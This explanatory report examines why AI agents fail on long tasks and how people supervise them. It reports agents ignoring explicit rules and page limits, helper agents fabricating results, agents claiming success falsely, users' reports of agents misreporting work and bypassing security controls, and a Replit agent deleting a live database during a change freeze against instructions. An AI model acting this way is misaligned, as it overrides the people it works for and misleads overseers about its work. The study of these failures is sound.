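An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would often help on the tasks with mixed results, but not on those it always failed.

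### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. An agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute of work that the task would take a human. This is the simple model from above with minutes as the steps. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, *h*, is the agent's half-life:

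success at length *t* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The rule also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

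Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, though Ord pointed out that combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

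#### A rate that falls?

Nine months later, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that allowed the failure rate to change during a task. It used the curve

success at length *t* = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* = 1 gives a constant failure rate, a lower value means that the rate falls as the task goes on, and a higher value means that it rises. Most agents had a *k* of about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. The table shows what two of these values imply for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

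| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Task length with 80% success | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Task length with 50% success | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |

With a falling rate, the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. Forecasts for highly reliable work are especially uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, even though much useful work needs 99% reliability.

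Results from ordinary work also conflict with a constant error rate. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded on 46% of research tasks that took two to four hours and 35% of those that took four to eight. With a constant error rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the second figure would be about 21%. However, the longer tasks may have been of a different kind.

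#### Or a mixture of easy and hard tasks?

A curve that seems to show a falling failure rate doesn't prove that the rate falls within any task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one, and attempts equal numbers of both. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks. If it had a 70% chance of getting through each hour of every task, it would complete 24% of four-hour tasks. It instead completes 36%, because it still does well on the easy ones, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

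Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves alone can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, then used repeated runs of the same tasks to learn more. If the rate is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed should therefore equal the chance of succeeding at a task twice as long, even if some tasks are harder than others. The task with the matching success rate is more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

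For the best models in METR's newer data, the matching task was typically only about 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older data, all five of the best models showed evidence of a rising rate. But in the newer data, this evidence was no longer clear for any of the ten best models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

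The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. Even if the result is right, it could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, for instance because their errors build up, or that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for them from the start. To tell which, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with addition, but using realistic work.

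### Two research projects that ended in rejection

Success rates also can't show which mistakes an agent repairs and which it builds on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton University with researchers from AISI and elsewhere, followed two long projects in detail. In each project, an agent worked on the central question of an unpublished paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the findings weren't public, the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

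The first project's goal was to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted separately by changing the numbers inside the model. The second's was to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a change in the data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the change was harmless.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and web access. They could delegate work to other agents and always check how much time and money they had left. They could also get reviews of their drafts from another agent, which saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

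Each paper's authors scored the agent's version. The first received 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second received 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The authors criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

#### What the agents repaired

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. When a later experiment seemed to overturn the second paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled their own early approaches.

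#### What they never reversed

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The agent on the personality project had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it decided to write a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods. One of the original authors objected that a few failed attempts can't support such a general claim.

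The agents didn't change course when criticized. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every one ended in a recommendation to reject. The AI reviews included many of the problems that human experts later raised, such as the hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

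The agents had plenty of resources left to start again. Each spent less than half its model usage budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review. During the extension, the agent on the personality project tried one new method in a nine-hour test, but it failed.

The agents also ignored explicit rules. Early on, they acknowledged the minimum exploration time in their instructions, but they then disregarded it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that some instructions got lost when the harness shortened the agents' context.

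The share of errors that the agents repaired, *r* in the simple model, depended heavily on the kind of error. It was close to 1 for crashes and faulty calculations, which produced a clear signal and needed only a limited fix. It was close to 0 for poor choices of research direction, where a repair meant discarding days of work. A single value of *r* would hide this difference, and one unrepaired error in research direction was enough to ruin each paper.

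#### Reasons for caution

Two projects are a very small sample, and both required original research, whereas many jobs need less creativity. The study also had no human comparison, and the original authors had spent months on their papers, so it's unclear how well a skilled researcher would have done in six days. The agents had to deliver a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, which may have led the TabPFN agent to make its sweeping negative claim.

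The reviewers may have been harsher than usual because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the missed page limit and the unused budgets don't depend on their judgement.

The main runs used one model in one harness. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent improved on the earlier run by using a real data set, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues haven't yet published results for stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5 or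 Claude Fable 5.

METR's November update provides some independent support. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the study, are both known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could have influenced the work. They published the reviews and many of the records, and they want to include researchers who disagree with them in future studies. Before the experiment, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in them.

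The coauthors don't agree on why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity once their first ideas had failed, and others think they had the necessary ideas but judged the evidence badly. A third view is that the agents became locked into their early conclusions and couldn't use later criticism. If the third view is right, starting a new agent without the old conclusions might help. OpenClaw let the agents do this themselves by creating helpers with an empty context, but they rarely used helpers to start again.

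## What causes the gaps, and are they closing?

No single cause explains all three weaknesses. Agents sometimes lack information, but they also fail when the information is in their context. Many results fit the idea that training mainly improves what a program can score. The gaps are narrowing fastest on work with clear feedback. In 2026, teams of agents wrote machine-checked proofs of famous theorems, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months. There is much less evidence of progress on work that nobody can score automatically.

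### Four explanations and what they predict

Each of four common explanations predicts a different remedy:

- The information isn't available to the agent. If so, agents should succeed once someone supplies it, and a stronger model shouldn't help much without it.
- Training rewards only what automatic scoring can detect. Agents should then do worst on conditions that no program checks, and improve when developers start to score those conditions.
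- The model lacks an ability, such as inferring what other people want or revising a belief. Agents should then fail even with all the evidence in their context, and a differently worded prompt shouldn't help much.
- The harness is poor. The same model should then do much better in another one.

More than one of these causes can apply at once. For example, a model may lack an ability it was never trained in and also be missing a fact that the harness deleted.

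### Facts that agents had but didn't use

Agents can't work out some requirements by reasoning, because only the user knows the relevant facts. In the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, the available evidence was not enough to determine about half of the requirements that users added later.

But missing information explains little of the result on TiGanEval, where agents could find the unstated requirements in the project or by experiment. They still did far worse than when they had full instructions, and only 5 of the 100 audited failures came mainly from skipping a decisive test. In StateMemBench, the current fact was always in the context, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually gave the trap answer.

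A full instruction gives an agent a fact and also makes clear that the work has to respect it, so the improvement that follows doesn't show that the agent lacked only the fact. An agent that reads in the online shop's logs that most timed-out payments went through already has the fact, but it still has to work out that a simple retry would charge customers twice.

### What training can score

A reward based on tests measures only what the tests check. This fits the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass. It is also consistent with agents losing more on TiGanEval's research tasks than on its software tasks, since violating a research requirement rarely causes a visible error.

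That difference could have causes besides training. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of one programmer's experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, notes that when a check is easy to run, developers can use it to train the model and the agent can use it during the job to find mistakes and keep trying. Software tasks often have both advantages, so comparing them with research tasks can't show which matters more.

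Experiments that changed the reward are better evidence. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking about real gaps, its questions also improved in a field it hadn't been trained on. After training for self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. These were small or older models, but the results suggest that developers can train neglected behaviour once they find a way to score it. GPT-5.1 passed fewer of the phone scenarios than GPT-5, possibly because training improved some behaviour and made the rest worse, but the pass rates alone can't show the cause.

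However, a clear score doesn't guarantee success. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, participants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked six models to beat a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

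People find this hard too. METR estimates that human participants need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be integrated, but that many weren't very original. Timing shows whether an idea worked, but the agent still has to come up with the idea.

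### Do agents lack a theory of mind?

Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, argues that models fall short as software engineers largely because they have a weak theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. It says models can fix a specific, reproducible bug but struggle to anticipate what users want, which is a large part of building software.

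The shop with the failing checkout shows why this is hard to test. Any current model can probably infer that customers don't want to pay twice. Finding out that a retry would charge them twice is harder, but that is a fact about payments. The agent also has to recognise the owner's false belief about what a timeout means, which does require a theory of mind. In the audit of failed runs, 10 of the 100 agents followed an owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. More than twice as many kept to a rule of their own instead of the project's documented one, which looks less like a failure to understand the owner.

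The phone scenarios depend more on what people want. When a user needed a setting only temporarily, agents often didn't plan to change it back. They may not have realised the user would want this, or training may never have penalised them for failing to do it.

A more direct test would use two versions of the same task, one that states every relevant fact about the project but leaves the agent to infer the user's wishes, and another that states the wishes but leaves the agent to find the facts. If Mechanize is right, agents should have more trouble inferring the wishes than finding the facts. Neither TiGanEval nor the phone scenarios makes this comparison.

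There is good evidence that models can revise their beliefs better than they usually do. On StateMemBench, prompting models to write a structured history of changing values helped much more than asking for an ordinary summary. Adding the word "Wait" made older models correct many planted errors. Short prompts couldn't have had these effects if the models had no ability to revise a belief.

The two six-day research projects are harder to explain this way. Reviewers repeatedly criticised the agents' work, yet the agents kept their early conclusions. They could see the criticism but seemed unable to judge how serious it was. METR found something similar in November 2026 when it asked models to score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. These results fit a lack of judgement, but also a lack of training, since developers have no answer key for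 the quality of an argument or a research plan.

### What a different harness changes

A better harness can greatly improve an agent's performance. For example, keeping an explicit record of the current state helped three recent models find the causes of more software failures. METR thinks better prompts could also fix many of the quality problems in the patches its maintainers rejected.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses instead of larger models. The essay appeared in May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's graph can't show whether he is right, because it shows how long the tasks are but not which part of the system improved.

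Other changes to the harness had little effect or did harm. Plan mode didn't help agents find unstated requirements, and several ways of shortening agents' histories made them less successful. The research project still failed with a new harness, although the model changed at the same time. Newer models can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, no longer needed the context resets that engineers had built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

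### Proofs that took agents days instead of years

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against any fixed limit on long work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since worked on formalizing the proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

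Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents also found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

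Without reliable correction, small errors would have ruined these projects. If each of the 29,500 theorems independently had a 0.01% chance of containing an uncaught error, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.9999^29,500, or about 5%.

#### Why a proof checker helps so much

A proof checker probably makes up for all three weaknesses, though neither company ran the same project without one to test this. The theorem to prove is an exact goal, so the agent doesn't have to guess what counts as a correct result. A lemma that passes the check remains proved as long as its definitions don't change, so the files form a lasting record of what is true. The checker also rejects every invalid step, so the agent can find its errors without doubting its own work.

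These advantages apply only to what the checker covers. Someone still has to make sure the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes. The checker also doesn't test whether a proof is concise. The first Fermat proof was more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. A second team of agents later wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

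#### How the agents coordinated

The agents had trouble with changing information even in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that Claude's early attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving them to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics, solved the problem.

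Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that agents have split it into. Agents can search the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on. Each statement has its own file, so many agents can work without editing the same text. A researcher also gave the team what TechRadar describes as occasional high-level guidance. The harness explanation fits this case well, because the agents succeeded once they had a reliable record outside their contexts.

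In November, Anthropic described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. This time, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first run. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, but didn't tell them how to organise the work.

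The Russian report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how AI agents organized their work on a proof. In the first ten minutes, their lead created five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. The agents had to prove 60 statements, and after about 27 minutes they had proved three. The lead then postponed 47 that helpers considered too difficult for the time available and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes.

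The team then went back to the difficult statements. One agent had estimated a less than 1% chance of finishing the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours.

The agents in the six-day research projects also set aside their most ambitious aims early, but never returned to them. The mathematicians' fixed list probably explains the difference. A postponed theorem stayed on the list until someone proved it, whereas a research agent could narrow its question and still deliver a paper. But the Fermat team also had a stronger model, and the harness encouraged its lead to keep going with 19 reminders of the remaining time.

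The second run, which Martin and colleagues call a toy experiment, doesn't show that agents can plan such a project from nothing. Much of what to prove had already been decided. The 60 statements included 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and the agents also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical approach, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

Human direction has also mattered for qualities that a checker can't measure. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes a later Axiom project that turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into roughly 16 million lines of checked code. The agents had a loose hierarchy and found many of their own tasks, but one of the company's Lean experts first had to teach them a human sense of taste. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says they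 have since picked up taste on their own.

### What OpenAI's research tasks show

Tasks inside an AI company are a better guide to ordinary work than theorems are. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks estimated at four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%.

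The rate varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, measured from August to October.

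| Kind of work | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25 |

Ease of checking can't be the only thing that affects how well agents do a task. Agents did worst on inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, even though programs can test much of this code. They did far better on communication, which rarely has an automatic score. The tasks probably differ in difficulty and in how many errors they tolerate. A status report with one clumsy sentence is still useful, but serving code may have to be fast, correct and compatible with several other systems at once.

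#### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI warned that part of the doubling since March could come from changes in what researchers delegate rather than from better agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, in equal amounts. With the success rates in the table, the average would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the work, the average would rise to about 66%, although the agents hadn't improved. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because the mix of work within each group can still change.

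The success rates could also understate how much the agents improved. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which may have been harder.

OpenAI's September analysis also left out much of the work most relevant to these gaps. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, which is especially likely to happen to work without a clear standard. In the same data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so success didn't always mean the agent had worked alone.

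#### A few minutes at 80% success

Naam estimated from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference is that METR's times are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster.

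Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. That adjustment makes sense for measuring technical skill. But users still have to deal with the wrong results when their requests are ambiguous, so the unadjusted figure may be closer to what they experience.

### Will more training be enough?

People who expect the gaps to close can point to how quickly AI companies are improving their models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration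 to higher spending and other inputs.

Faster research would give developers more chances to find ways to score neglected behaviour. Agents also show signs of progress on work without a clear score. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

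The gap may last because much ordinary work is hard to turn into an automatic reward. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace goals may be unclear at first and change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's finding about Anthropic applies only to tasks that are easy to measure, so it doesn't show that progress on other work has doubled too. On the phone scenarios, newer models haven't improved steadily.

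Judging by the evidence, training will probably close much of the gap for requirements that a program or reviewer can check once somebody has thought of them, such as following a project's conventions or reporting which files the agent hasn't read. Progress will probably be slower where the right answer depends on one person's preferences or becomes clear only months later.

A fair test would follow several generations of models on new tasks that developers couldn't have used for training. Automatic checks that the agent can run would grade each piece of work, and experts would grade it separately against standards that nobody wrote down for the agent. If skill on scored work carries over to unscored work, experts should accept a larger share of technically correct work as models improve. A similar share rose on Senior SWE-Bench between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, though language models were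 the judges. If the share that experts accept stopped rising well short of 100% while almost every solution passed the automatic checks, that would support the view that unscored work lags behind.

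## What do the gaps mean for the people who supervise agents?

A supervisor has to check an agent's work against its purpose, find out what the agent is assuming, and verify its reports of success. Many organisations don't have enough people for this. At one software company, code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and people commented on a much smaller share of them. Approving an agent's actions one at a time is a poor substitute, because a series of permitted steps can still lead to a result nobody wanted.

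### What to check for each weakness

Because agents miss implicit requirements, work can match the written instruction and still fail. At the clinic, a supervisor who checks the work only against the instruction might see the new calendar library, find all the appointments in place and approve it. But a booking system is meant to get patients to their appointments at the right time, so the supervisor also has to check the times in a few confirmations, including one for a patient in another time zone.

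Supervisors don't know every requirement either. The owner of the online shop didn't know that timed-out payments usually went through. So it helps to ask the agent what it found in the project that the instruction didn't mention, and to check the evidence behind any surprising finding.

Because agents lose track of changes, a supervisor should also check the agent's assumptions during the work. The clinic could ask for a short list of what the agent has changed, which names and settings now apply, and which decisions still stand. If the list has the database table as "appointments", the supervisor can correct the name before the agent uses it in a script. The list may be wrong, so the supervisor should compare a few entries with the files.

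Agents also leave their own errors in place and often report success anyway. In *Babysitting the Agent*, the developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes clicking through every new feature of an app after the agent declares it finished, and finding the part that doesn't work. The state of the database, the running program, or a test result from after the agent's last change is better evidence than its closing message.

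### How much faulty work gets past a review?

Suppose an agent does 46 of 100 tasks correctly, the success rate OpenAI reported for research tasks of two to four hours. We also assume that a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty results and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

- Of the 54 faulty results, the reviewer rejects 43.2 and accepts 10.8.
- Of the 46 good results, the reviewer rejects 2.3 and accepts 43.7.

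The reviewer accepts 54.5 results in total, and 10.8 of them are faulty, or about 20%. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks done correctly, *d* the share of faulty work that the review catches and *f* the share of good work that it wrongly rejects, the faulty share of accepted work is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*(1 − *f*)]

The share of accepted results that are faulty depends heavily on how good the work was before review. With the same reviewer, about 5% of accepted results would be faulty if the agent did 79% of tasks correctly, and about 39% if it did only 25% correctly. If the agent did 46% correctly, the reviewer would have to catch about 96% of the faulty work to get the faulty share down to 5%.

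Now suppose that half of the 54 faulty results fail only because they violate a requirement the reviewer doesn't know about. The reviewer accepts all 27 of these, plus 5.4 of the other 27. About 43% of the accepted results are now faulty (32.4 of 76.1). The reviewer also rejects about 24 results instead of 45, so the agent appears to be doing better work.

Although it is extreme to assume that reviewers miss all such faults, real reviewers can miss nearly all of them. In the BOBA test, most of the models accepted the large majority of solutions built on false assumptions.

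#### Why a second model can miss the same requirement

A second review helps a great deal with ordinary faults but very little with hidden requirements. For the same example, the table shows the percentage of accepted results that are faulty. With two reviews, both reviewers must accept a result, and each independently catches 80% of the faults it can recognise.

| | One review | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|
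| The reviewers know every requirement | 20 | 5 |
| Half of the faulty results violate only a requirement unknown to both | 43 | 40 |

A second model given only the user's instruction lacks the same facts as the first, however capable it is. A different company's model may expose more coding errors, but it won't reveal that some patients live in another time zone.

Models also tend to notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so the AI reviews still added to what a human panel found. In a trial at the AI conference AAAI, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of survey respondents found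 the AI reviews useful. But 49% thought the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed.

Reviewing a paper differs from checking an agent's work, but the remedy for shared omissions is probably similar. A second reviewer needs access to the project and its records, and needs to know the purpose of the job. It may also help if this reviewer lists the requirements itself before reading the first agent's summary, because the summary could pass on a wrong assumption.

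### How much work is left for people?

People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI analysed in September 2026. The figure doesn't show how long the interventions took or whether people were correcting errors or answering questions. It also excludes help with tasks that failed.

Each researcher also has a growing amount of agent work to follow. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and more researchers were running at least four agents at once. At that ratio, a full-time supervisor would have about 19 minutes to review each hour of agent time.

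#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company announced a goal of doubling its engineers' productivity with AI, and it measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer. Output per active developer reached about twice its earlier level in April 2026.

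The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company handled this mostly by automating reviews. The table shows the approximate percentage of pull requests that received each kind of review.

| Kind of review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
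| Automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Careful human review therefore grew with the number of reviewers but not with the amount of code. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, about nine times as many went without human review.

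There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The measures would also miss an agent's failure to meet an unstated requirement if nobody noticed it within a few weeks.

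The company was unusually favourable, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may gain less. To avoid the same shift in reviewing, a company would have to set a target for the amount of careful review as well as output.

#### Eight scientific programs

Work also shifted from writing code to checking it in eight projects that used agents to modernise scientific software, mostly for biology. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026), Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected accounts from the people who ran them. In seven of the projects, people spent most of their effort deciding what counted as correct, building ways to check it and investigating differences. They found that an agent's own assessment was not reliable evidence that the work was complete.

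RustQC, a new program that checks the quality of genetic data, processed one large data set in under 15 minutes, while the 15 older tools it replaced took more than 15 hours. But The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that RustQC's lead developer, Philip Ewels, never let the AI models judge the accuracy of their own work. He calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss."

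One team rewrote bayesm, a package of statistical methods, then had agents add new methods. The results looked plausible, but in one method the agent had used the inverse of an important setting, and a separate bug distorted the calculation. The team found that bug only by running the method on thousands of artificial data sets with known answers.

The checks can also be wrong. In a project that inserts known mutations into genetic data, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agent changed correct code in response. A supervisor therefore has to review the checks as well as the work, especially any checks that an agent helped write.

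In the eighth project, people did almost nothing after the first prompt. The goal was to make a program faster without changing a single byte of its output, so the agent could build its own tests. Few jobs have such a complete definition of success. Li and colleagues chose the projects after the work was finished and relied on the contributors' own accounts, so the report can't show how often such projects succeed. OpenAI published the report and employs its lead authors.

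#### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what goes wrong from the user's point of view. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent hadn't carried out a task in the way the user expected. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 types. The most common were:

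- continuing to run without making progress (15.4%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%)
- departing from the expected or agreed plan (11.5%)
- misreporting what the agent had done (10.3%)

These percentages don't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post about. Mittal and colleagues also left out cases where the agent simply couldn't do the task, and none of their types exactly matches missing an implicit requirement. The study is therefore more informative about poor conduct and false reports than about the three weaknesses as a whole.

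They then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types of failure. Before seeing any examples, only 36 could describe a specific failure they had experienced. After seeing examples, for instance, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A supervisor who relies on memory to decide what to check will probably miss some common problems.

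Participants expected the most serious failures, such as bypassing security controls or acting without permission, to be the hardest to notice. This may partly reflect unfamiliarity, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Each type of failure had only 14 to 17 ratings.

Changing the agent's instructions was the most common lasting remedy participants described (36% of lasting remedies). That can help when an instruction was unclear, but users can't add a requirement they don't know about. One participant instead routinely read the file changes before accepting them and didn't trust the agent's summary.

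### Why approving each step isn't enough

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that this happened during a "freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

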